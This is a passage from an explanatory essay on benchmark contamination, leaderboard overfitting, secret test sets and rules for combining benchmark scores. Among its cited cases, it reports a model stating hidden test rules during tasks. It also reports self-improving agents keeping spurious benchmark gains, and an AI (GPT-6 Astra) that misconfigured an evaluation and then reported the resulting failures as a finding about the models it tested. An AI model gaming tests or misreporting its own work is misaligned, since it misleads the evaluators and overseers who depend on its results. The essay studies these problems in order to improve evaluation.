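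ARC Prize now reports one score under the standard harness and another with a provider adapter. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, as the developer intended. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort, but between 17.5% and 62.7% under the standard harness. The difference between the two setups seems to come mainly from what the model retains, and hardly at all from how long it reasons before a move.

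OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score (EconoTimes, 2026). That score fairly represents what a customer can get from the model, since the adapter gives no help specific to the games. The standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions, though it partly measures how well a model performs after losing its reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard score.

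It is harder to judge harnesses that use a general method but were designed with ARC-AGI in mind. Poetiq's software, for example, has a model write a program for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, runs the program, corrects its errors and combines several attempts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that when a critic objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI, Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was for general use. Writing a program and checking it is useful elsewhere too, but the puzzles suit this method unusually well because each one comes with examples to check the program against.

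The 2026 competition shows how well a prepared system can do on games its designers have not seen. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the interim leaderboard with an openly available model on a single graphics card. The system tries out a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. It does not train on the test games. Such systems do learn new games, so their scores do not come from memorised answers. But their designers knew what kind of game to expect, and testing on secret games of the same kind cannot measure how much the score depends on that knowledge. To measure this, an evaluator would have to run the same harness, unchanged, on a quite different benchmark.

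## Choosing many benchmarks and keeping some secret

Requiring good performance across many benchmarks assumes that a system prepared for certain tests will do worse on others. Researchers have checked this by deliberately training models to cheat, and their results support the assumption only for tests that the developer did not prepare for. An evaluator therefore has to keep some of the benchmarks secret from developers.

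### Practising for one benchmark or for all of them

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, gave four small language models further training on benchmark data, then tested them on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. They cheated in four degrees. The mildest was to train on the practice questions that come with MMLU. Next they used the training sets of all 16 benchmarks, then added the exact prompts used in testing, and finally added the test questions themselves. These are some of the scores of their largest model, Llama 2 7B:

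| Further training on | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | CoQA (questions about a text) | C3 (Chinese reading comprehension) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.95% | 12.96% | 25.88% | 37.72% |
| MMLU's practice questions | 51.61% | 2.43% | 0.00% | 78.10% |
| All training sets | 52.15% | 23.88% | 57.70% | 78.31% |
| All training sets and test prompts | 56.04% | 30.17% | 63.78% | 78.62% |
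| All of these and the test questions | 96.34% | 37.60% | 81.52% | 98.62% |

Training a model for MMLU alone raised its five-shot MMLU score by almost 9 points but sharply lowered its scores on GSM8K and CoQA. An evaluator using a varied set of benchmarks would notice those drops at once. However, the model's score on C3, a Chinese multiple-choice test, doubled even though MMLU is in English. The model had probably become better at multiple-choice questions in general, like the newer models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied. An evaluator using only multiple-choice tests could therefore have missed the problem.

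Llama 2 7B showed no such trace after training on all the training sets. It improved on all 16 benchmarks without having seen any test questions. The effect was less uniform in the other models, and phi-1.5 got worse on half of the benchmarks. But Llama 2's results show that testing a model on 16 known benchmarks may not reveal that its developer trained it for all of them.

Training on the test questions had the largest effect. It raised phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to 75.05% on MMLU. LLaMA 65B, a model 50 times its size, scored 64.50% without cheating.

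Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on three tasks outside the battery. After training on all 16 training sets, Llama 2 7B solved 8.54% of HumanEval's programming problems within ten attempts, down from 26.83%. Its score for summarising news articles fell from 8.67 to 0.25. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on general instructions, as developers usually do before releasing a model, and this hid part of the damage. The HumanEval score recovered to 20.73%, against 28.66% for a model with the same fine-tuning and no cheating, and the summarising score recovered almost completely. (The programming instructions came from CodeAlpaca, in which Yang and colleagues later found reworded HumanEval problems, so some of the recovery may itself be contamination.)

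The damage was probably worse than it would be in practice, because Zhou and colleagues trained the models only on benchmark data. They acknowledge that mixing in other data could give different results. A developer who added some benchmark data to a large body of ordinary text might see no losses elsewhere, so an evaluator should not expect cheating to lower any score. A more dependable sign of cheating is that scores rise on the battery but not on tests outside it.

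Zhou and colleagues recommend using more benchmarks from diverse sources, including tests of basic abilities such as writing text.

### Models trained on nearly the whole battery

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) cheated on HELM-lite by training six models directly on its test questions. HELM-lite is a public suite of ten tests covering law, medicine, translation, mathematics and other subjects. The models were old and tiny, with 23 million to 220 million parameters.

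Models trained on one test did very well on it and failed the rest. For example, a 69-million-parameter version of BART, a 2019 language model, scored 89.71% on MMLU but below 3% on the other nine tests. Its MMLU score was higher than that of any model on the public leaderboard in May 2025. Requiring good scores on even one more benchmark would have exposed the model.

The researchers then trained models on nine of the ten tests. When they left out OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the 139-million-parameter BART beat the leading model on each of the other nine but scored zero on OpenBookQA. To anyone who saw only the nine scores, it would have looked like the best language model. Schaeffer had already parodied such results in the paper *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (2023).

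The table shows what two of the models scored on tests left out of their training:

| Test left out | Best model on the leaderboard | BART (139 million parameters) | T5 (220 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.90% | 0.40% | 23.43% |
| LegalBench (law) | 75.70% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GSM8K | 95.60% | 2.20% | 1.80% |
| NQ-Open | 82.90% | 68.23% | 75.82% |
| NQ-Closed | 50.20% | 71.40% | 77.84% |

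The last two rows are exceptions that Hasan and colleagues do not discuss. NQ-Open and NQ-Closed both take their questions from the Natural Questions dataset. In the open version the model also receives a passage to consult, and in the closed version it must answer from memory. Training on one version was in effect training on the other, and both models beat the leader on NQ-Closed without having trained on it. Leaving out a test therefore reveals nothing if a closely related one stays in. An evaluator should count such a pair as one benchmark.

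Scores on the other tests also fell further than an evaluator should usually expect. MMLU has four options per question, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. BART scored 0.40%, so it was hardly ever naming an option. These models had little general ability, whereas a large modern model that had memorised nine tests would still do fairly well on the tenth.

Hasan and colleagues do not mention few-shot prompts, but they followed HELM-lite's evaluation procedure, which normally puts a few worked examples in the prompt. Including the examples would make little difference, because the models had memorised the answers.

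A recent case suggests that models not deliberately built to cheat can also have this problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available base models on 20 benchmarks. In a separate run, the researchers gave each model worked examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often continued with other questions from the same test and their answers. In one HumanEval problem it reproduced the misspelling "examble". Over the whole run it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K.

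ERNIE had the highest average score of the four models, 85.17%. When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, its average fell to 68.55%, the lowest of the four, while two of the other models lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of those items without having seen them. In Wei and colleagues' formula, the correction sets *p* to 1 and *c* to 0 for every reproduced item. ERNIE may therefore not be the weakest of the four, but its lead is not credible, even though the average covered 20 benchmarks, more than many evaluators use.

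### The odds of catching a cheat

Suppose that an evaluator has 100 benchmarks available, and that a developer's cheating covers 90 of them. Running all 100 would certainly include the ten that the cheating missed. But this is expensive, and a secret benchmark becomes a little less secret every time someone runs it. The evaluator could instead wait until the developer has submitted a final version, and then draw *k* benchmarks at random. The chance that the draw contains none of the ten uncovered benchmarks is

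P(miss) = (90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × …, with *k* factors.

The first factor is the chance that the first benchmark drawn is a covered one. That leaves 89 covered benchmarks among 99, and so on. For a draw of 10, the product is 0.33, so the cheat has one chance in three of escaping. For a draw of 20 it is 0.10, and it takes a draw of 25 to bring it just below 0.05. The result depends heavily on how much the cheating covers:

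| Benchmarks covered, out of 100 | Chance of escaping a draw of 10 | Chance of escaping a draw of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0006 | below 0.000001 |
| 90 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A small random sample is enough to catch a developer who has prepared for half of the benchmarks, but it will probably miss one who has prepared for nearly all of them.

These figures are optimistic, because they assume that one uncovered benchmark is enough to expose the cheat. That would be true of Hasan and colleagues' models, which scored close to zero on most unfamiliar tests. But even a good system that hasn't cheated could score low on one benchmark. If the evaluator requires at least two uncovered benchmarks, a draw of 20 includes them only 64% of the time. Related benchmarks lower the odds further, because a cheat that covers NQ-Open also covers most of NQ-Closed.

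Most importantly, keeping the draw secret does little good if the benchmarks are public, because a developer can train on all 100 and pass whichever ones are drawn. At least some of the benchmarks therefore have to be held out.

### How secret tests wear out

A developer can still see a test that is hidden from the model. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, the model has to follow instructions and pass tests it cannot see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, which the instructions don't mention. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, listed all four ranges when asked to list its instructions. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic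 judge counted these cases, so some may be good guesses, but the exact vocal ranges would be hard to guess.

A test can become less reliable with repeated use even if none of its questions leak, because the developer learns something about the questions from every score. If a developer submits many versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best, that version's score will be too high, for the same reason that a score is too high when an evaluator reports the best of several prompts.

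Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how this worked on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. Its questions are always new, so nobody can memorise an answer key. But the site allowed some companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the rating they preferred. Among the private versions tested between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

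To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The difference was within the margin of error of about 20 points, so a company that is allowed to choose between ratings gains an unfair advantage. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which they considered good enough to release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality, in which case it is reasonable to pick the better version, but the site's visitors can't tell how much of a published rating is due to luck.

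Companies with more models on the site also collected more of its questions, which they could use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so the gain was largely overfitting to one kind of test. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies does not depend on their view of their rivals. They recommend that the site publish every rating and limit how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three.

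Breadth makes the feedback problem worse. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, showed this with an attack on four multi-task suites. The attacker never sees the correct answers and works only from published scores:

1. Choose two existing models with different strengths.
2. Make up a random rule that sends each question to one model or the other, and submit the result as if it were a new system.
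3. Repeat this thousands of times. By luck, some rules will send more of the hidden questions to the model that can answer them.
4. Combine the rules that scored well by majority vote, and submit the combination.

The final system contains no new ability. It has only absorbed accidental information about which model does better on those particular questions. Allouah and Duchi ran the attack 250 times on each suite, using 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. They counted how often the final system ranked first on the hidden test but not on a second set of questions that had played no part in the attack:

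| Suite | Leaderboard shows only new overall records | Leaderboard shows scores task by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

In the task-by-task condition, the leaderboard still withheld any submission that an earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. But there are many ways to be the best at some mixture of tasks, so many more submissions produced feedback. The final system did not rank first on the second set of questions in any of the trials.

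Allouah and Duchi also proved how large a hidden test must be to remain accurate after *k* submissions in the worst case. For a small, fixed number of tasks, the size must grow in proportion to log *k*. Once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of log *k*, it must grow in proportion to √*k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the required size in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second.

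An evaluator therefore has to choose between informing readers and protecting the test. Scores for each benchmark show weaknesses that an overall average can hide, but they also help a developer tune against secret questions. One compromise is to publish a result only if it improves on earlier ones by a clear margin. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the attack produced a false winner in 8.4% of trials with overall scores, but still in 66.8% with task scores. The evaluator could also withhold the detailed scores until after retiring the questions.

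Ordinary use of a test causes much less overfitting than this attack. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of over a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting from repeated submissions. Other researchers rebuilt two famous image-recognition tests with new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other, but according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), most of the drop came from differences between the old and new pictures. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) likewise states that heavily used benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests.

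Most of this reassuring evidence comes from people submitting systems by hand to contests with a single score. AI agents can now repeatedly propose changes to themselves, test them on a benchmark and keep the ones that seem to help. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) found that, under existing methods, up to 20.7% of the changes such agents kept were not real improvements. A stricter statistical test that accounted for the repeated use of the benchmark reduced this to zero, and final performance stayed within 0.04 points of the best alternative.

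### Keeping tests unknown, and what it costs in openness

The simplest protection is a private set of questions that only the evaluator holds. It is most informative alongside a public set of the same kind and difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running both under identical conditions and calculating

gap = score on the public set − score on the matched private set.

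A model that has memorised public questions should score much higher on them than on private ones. In one such comparison of 20 models, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a private imitation of GSM8K lowered accuracy by up to 13% in some model families. A private set can also provide evidence that models have not benefited from memorisation. For 47 model configurations tested on *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, ability estimates from the public and private questions had a correlation of about 0.97 and were nearly equal in size. The similar size matters because the correlation could be just as high if every model had gained the same amount from public questions. The method depends on the two sets being equally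 hard, which is difficult to guarantee.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. It found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and advises against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a large difference. Saturation can also come from real progress, so a private benchmark that saturates has not necessarily failed to prevent cheating.

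The disadvantage of a private set is that outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious flaws in most of the problems it examined, and other researchers could have found them too because the problems were public. With a private set, readers have to trust that the evaluator's questions and scoring are sound and that no developer has had special access. If the questions pass through developers' servers, as ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles do, the evaluator has to trust the developers too.

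Regularly writing new questions keeps a benchmark more open, because the evaluator can publish each batch after using it, and anyone can then look for mistakes. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and rotating hidden subsets. However, writing new questions takes work, and Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that it removes the steady baseline, since a higher score next year might only mean that the new questions are easier. Running a few older models on each new batch would help to measure changes in difficulty, as long as their developers still make them available.

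Altering existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. The benchmark MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score dropped from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's dropped from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Heavy practice on the same kind of task can still inflate scores on both new and altered tasks.

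*CapBencher* proposes publishing all the questions while hiding some of the correct answers. The evaluator changes each question so that it has several correct answers, then publishes only one, chosen at random. An invented example is "Work out 6 × 7, then add either 1 or 2". Both 43 and 44 are correct, but the published key might contain only 44. A model that has not seen the key can match it only half the time on average, however able it is. A model that scores well above 50% must have obtained information about the key, either from its training data or through repeated submissions.

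With 1,000 such questions, the standard error at 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 points. A score of 55% would be about three standard errors above the limit, which would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tests. Such a score is good evidence of leaked answers, and outsiders can check for it without access to the model's training data. But the test detects leaks only when they push the score above the limit. A model that can solve 60% of the problems would score about 30% without leaked answers, so it could gain nearly 20 points from them and stay below the limit. The test also fails to detect practice on thousands of similar problems, since practice does not reveal which answer the evaluator picked. The method sacrifices little openness, because anyone can read the questions and run the test, although the public key no longer shows every correct answer.

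Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. The evaluator would run each question through a widely used model and, instead of the text, publish only some of the internal numbers that the model needs to begin its answer. Developers would then translate those numbers into a form their own models can use. This is still a proposal, and it requires that nobody can reconstruct the text from the numbers and that the translation is accurate enough not to distort the scores. Anyone could run the test, but apart from a few published samples, people could not read the questions to check whether they were fair.

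## Combining the scores so that a narrow system shows

Many benchmarks can still fail to test breadth, because evaluators usually reduce the scores to a single number or ranking. If good scores can make up for a bad one, a system can fail a whole benchmark and still rank first.

### What each rule does to a cheat

Suppose a system takes *m* benchmarks and scores *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>m</sub>. These are the main ways to combine the scores:

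- **Mean:** (*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>m</sub>) / *m*. GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU use this rule.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the *m* scores.
- **Pass mark on every benchmark:** the system passes only if *s*<sub>j</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>j</sub> for every benchmark *j*, where *t*<sub>j</sub> is that benchmark's pass mark. The Metaculus question about weakly general AI works this way.
- **Win rate:** the average over all benchmarks of (rivals beaten) / (number of rivals). Ranking systems by their average rank gives the same order, as long as there are no ties.

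Hasan and colleagues' HELM-lite results show how much the choice of how to combine scores matters. The table compares the best leaderboard score on each test with the score of their 69-million-parameter BART, which they had trained on the questions of every test except OpenBookQA.

| Test | Best leaderboard score | BART |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.90 | 88.50 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 86.30 | 86.49 |
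| LegalBench (law) | 75.70 | 99.47 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 80.40 | 97.75 |
| WMT (translation) | 26.20 | 73.80 |
| GSM8K | 95.60 | 98.02 |
| MATH | 92.00 | 93.48 |
| NQ-Open | 82.90 | 99.43 |
| NQ-Closed | 50.20 | 99.79 |
| OpenBookQA | 97.20 | 0.00 |
| **Mean** | **76.74** | **83.67** |
| **Minimum** | **26.20** | **0.00** |

BART wins by 7 points on the mean, even though the middle column combines the best results of several models and is therefore harder to beat than any one of them. BART's gains on translation and NQ-Closed alone (47.60 and 49.59 points) cancel out its loss on OpenBookQA. Memorising answers raises the mean most on tests where scores without memorisation are low. BART also comes first on nine of the ten tests, a win rate of 90%, but it loses on the minimum.

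These averages are only illustrative, because the tests use different metrics. WMT uses BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation. Good translations of the same text can differ in wording, so a BLEU score of 26 is not comparable to 26% on an exam.

Mixing metrics can also undermine the minimum. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so a cheat that guessed would score about 25% instead of zero. The minimum would then be 25.0 for the cheat and 26.2 for the leaderboard, which is too small a difference to expose the cheat. The geometric mean, the *m*th root of the product of the scores, has a similar weakness. It gives BART zero, but if BART guessed its way to 25% on OpenBookQA, its geometric mean would be 81.2, higher than the leaderboard's 72.4.

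The evaluator can avoid this by rescaling each score before taking the minimum:

rescaled score = (score − score from guessing) / (reference score − score from guessing)

If the reference is the best leaderboard score, the guessing cheat gets 0 on OpenBookQA and the leaderboard gets 1 on every test. Setting a separate pass mark for each test also exposes a narrow system. If each pass mark were 90% of the best leaderboard score, BART would pass nine tests and fail OpenBookQA, where it would need 87.5%.

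The stricter rules also fail honest systems more often. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten benchmarks with 100 questions each. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so the lowest of the ten will be about 6 points too low on average, just as the best of several prompts looks too good. If a system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent benchmarks, its chance of passing them all is only 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 60%. Faulty questions can also make an honest system fail. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, an honest system may be unable to score much above 70%. Before failing a system on one low score, the evaluator should check that benchmark's questions and repeat the test with new ones.

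### How many tests a cheat has to cover

The rule for combining scores also determines how much cheating it takes to come first. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treated the tasks in a suite as voters and the models as candidates. Training on a task's questions is then like bribing a voter to put a particular candidate first. They calculated how many tasks each model's developer would have to train on to top the leaderboard, assuming this training produced a perfect score on those tasks and did not change the model's scores on the others.

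Under the mean, the developer should train on the tasks where the model has most to gain, until the total gain reaches

*m* × (leader's mean − own mean).

For example, a model that is 12 points behind on average across a suite of 57 tasks has to gain 12 × 57 = 684 points in total to catch up. If training on a task adds 45 points to its score, training on 16 tasks is enough.

Gordienko and colleagues applied this to the results of 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model:

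| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Matching or beating every rival on at least half of the tasks | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Win rate is the hardest to manipulate because it ignores the margin by which one system beats another. A memorised score of 100% on one benchmark can make up for several weak results when scores are averaged, but it adds no more to the win rate than a narrow first place would.

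The assumptions favour the cheat, since training on leaked questions rarely gives a perfect score and can lower other scores, as Zhou and colleagues found. Models already close to the top need far less cheating to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of the models could have taken first place by training on five subjects or fewer if ranked by mean score, compared with 5% if ranked by win rate.

A scoring rule can make cheating laborious and still fail to expose a developer who has done the work. Hasan and colleagues' BART had covered 90% of its suite, about the share needed to do well on win rate in BIG-Bench Hard. Taking the minimum score would expose it, because it has no ability to fall back on in the remaining 10%. But if a capable model is weak in only two subjects, its developer can manipulate the minimum with little work by training on just those two. Secret tests are still needed under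 any scoring rule.

Win rate has another drawback, which is that a system's position depends on which rivals are in the table. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
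| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B tie for first place with 10 wins each over other models. Adding model D, which never comes first, does not change the order of the other three on any task. But B beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six, so B now leads by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt give A 17, but the rankings add up to 16.) HELM originally used win rate but switched to the mean score for its 2025 suite, HELM Capabilities, partly for this reason.

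### Rankings that depend on the choice of tasks

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the rule for combining their scores. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible subset of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 produced a different top three. On a suite of image tasks, the best of 32 models was not the same across the three categories of task (natural, specialised and structured images).

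The result means that a claim to be the best model "across eight tasks" may depend on which eight they are. It doesn't mean that a change of tasks would put a poor model ahead of a good one, because many of the SuperGLUE models were variations on a single design and small differences could easily reorder them.

Choosing tasks also sets their weights, because an omitted task has a weight of zero. Two of the image tasks use the same pictures, so those pictures count twice in the average. In a set of Atari games, programs beat human scores on a few games by such large factors that these games dominate the mean, so many researchers report the median instead. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the mean with rules from voting theory, but a voting rule still counts a duplicated task twice.

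Zhang and Hardt tested how much changing the benchmarks' weights could alter a ranking. They gave random labels to some of a benchmark's questions, which brings the models' scores closer together without changing their expected order. This reduces the benchmark's influence on the mean, as lowering its weight would. They then searched for the combination of changes that would change the overall ranking most, and compared the result with the suite's diversity, which is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

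SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst combination found reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks ranged from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs could be reversed. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96. These are extreme cases, since the search could nearly eliminate a benchmark. But even when at least half of each benchmark's labels had to stay intact, one model's rank on the Open LLM Leaderboard could shift by 45% of the length of the table.

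The breadth requirement calls for benchmarks that differ, but the more they differ, the more the overall ranking depends on weights that nobody can fully justify. Readers could choose their own weights, but Allouah and Duchi proved that this can make a hidden test become unreliable sooner. Pass marks avoid much of the weighting problem, because the evaluator checks only whether a system is good enough on each benchmark and doesn't need to compare a point in translation with a point in mathematics. The evaluator still has to justify the choice of benchmarks and pass marks.

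Dehghani and colleagues object to the demand for all-round performance itself. When models score closely, one poor result can lower a model's average below those of its rivals, even if that model is excellent at the only task a user needs. This is a good reason not to choose a translation system by its average over ten subjects, but it doesn't justify dropping the breadth requirement when a developer claims that a system has general capability.

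### Whether many benchmarks are many measurements

Benchmarks that rank models in nearly the same order provide less information than their number suggests. If every pair of benchmarks has correlation ρ, then averaging *m* of them removes as much random variation as averaging

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. With ρ = 0.8, ten benchmarks are worth about 1.22 unrelated measurements, and a hundred are worth 1.25.

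Factor analysis is a method for finding out how many separate things a set of tests measures. The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between columns. With one factor, the equation is

score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = average for *j* + λ<sub>j</sub> × *f*<sub>i</sub> + remainder.

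Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the model's level on the factor, and λ<sub>j</sub> is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. If the remainders are small, one number per model predicts most of the table.

A single factor often explains most of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 88 from GLUE, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a related method on about 100 models, and found that one component explained about 80% of the variation and three about 97%. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors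 (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted better than one.

One interpretation is that the main factor is a real general ability. A model that is better at following an argument should do better in law, medicine and mathematics. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt's experiment gives this some support. After the models had equal practice, a single factor explained nearly all the remaining differences, so unequal practice had apparently hidden a common factor more than it had created one.

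The other interpretation is that developers train on much the same web pages and aim at the same well-known benchmarks. Models prepared more thoroughly for those benchmarks will score higher on all of them, as Llama 2 7B did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. If only some developers prepared their models like this, a factor analysis would find a "general" factor that partly measured preparation.

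The choice of models can also inflate a factor. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size would correlate strongly with arithmetic skill, because both increase with age. Collections of language models likewise range from tiny to enormous, so any scores that improve with size will correlate with one another. Many of the models are also closely related. The 4,507 models in Gordienko and colleagues' data came from only 718 accounts.

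*Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a general factor in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac say it is still undecided whether the models show mainly intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning what they have been taught. Factor analysis cannot settle this, because both would produce the same correlations.

A strong common factor across benchmarks helps an evaluator spot a narrow system. If scores on MMLU and OpenBookQA normally rise together, a model with 88.5% on one and zero on the other stands out. The evaluator can predict each score from the model's other scores and investigate any large difference.

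### A capability index and hand-graded work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting these values to all the known scores makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, and makes a high score on a hard benchmark count for more than one on an easy benchmark. The index assumes a single main factor and estimates each model's level on it, without requiring the model to do well on every benchmark.

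That single number can hide differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On a version limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. The two-point lead on the overall index is also small, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) later gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166.

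Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. People graded the results against the same requirements they would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average. The two models were also close on the index.

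*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the index. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

The gap could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's developer had prepared it more closely for the kinds of benchmark in the index. It could also arise without overfitting, if the index covers too little open-ended work. The comparison is also small. The October round had 11 tasks, and if November's had a similar number, two or three of them could account for much of the difference. Still, a tie on a broad index is not a safe basis for predicting that two models will perform equally well at work.

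GDPx, another test of valuable work, put the models in the opposite order. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and biology, and leaves out industries, such as government and real estate, where its designers expect the best models to matter less. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite calling it bad at software engineering. Both tests are meant to measure realistic work, so the disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of tasks.

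The Epoch results also depend on how the graders combine requirements. The 65% is a mean over the items on a list, but Epoch requires 100% before it will hand a task over to a model. Hong and colleagues note that a 65% score is still a failed task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Other parts of such a report could earn marks, but the conclusion would be wrong. On the other hand, the average excludes a chart-making task that Epoch dropped once Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

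### Measuring generality separately

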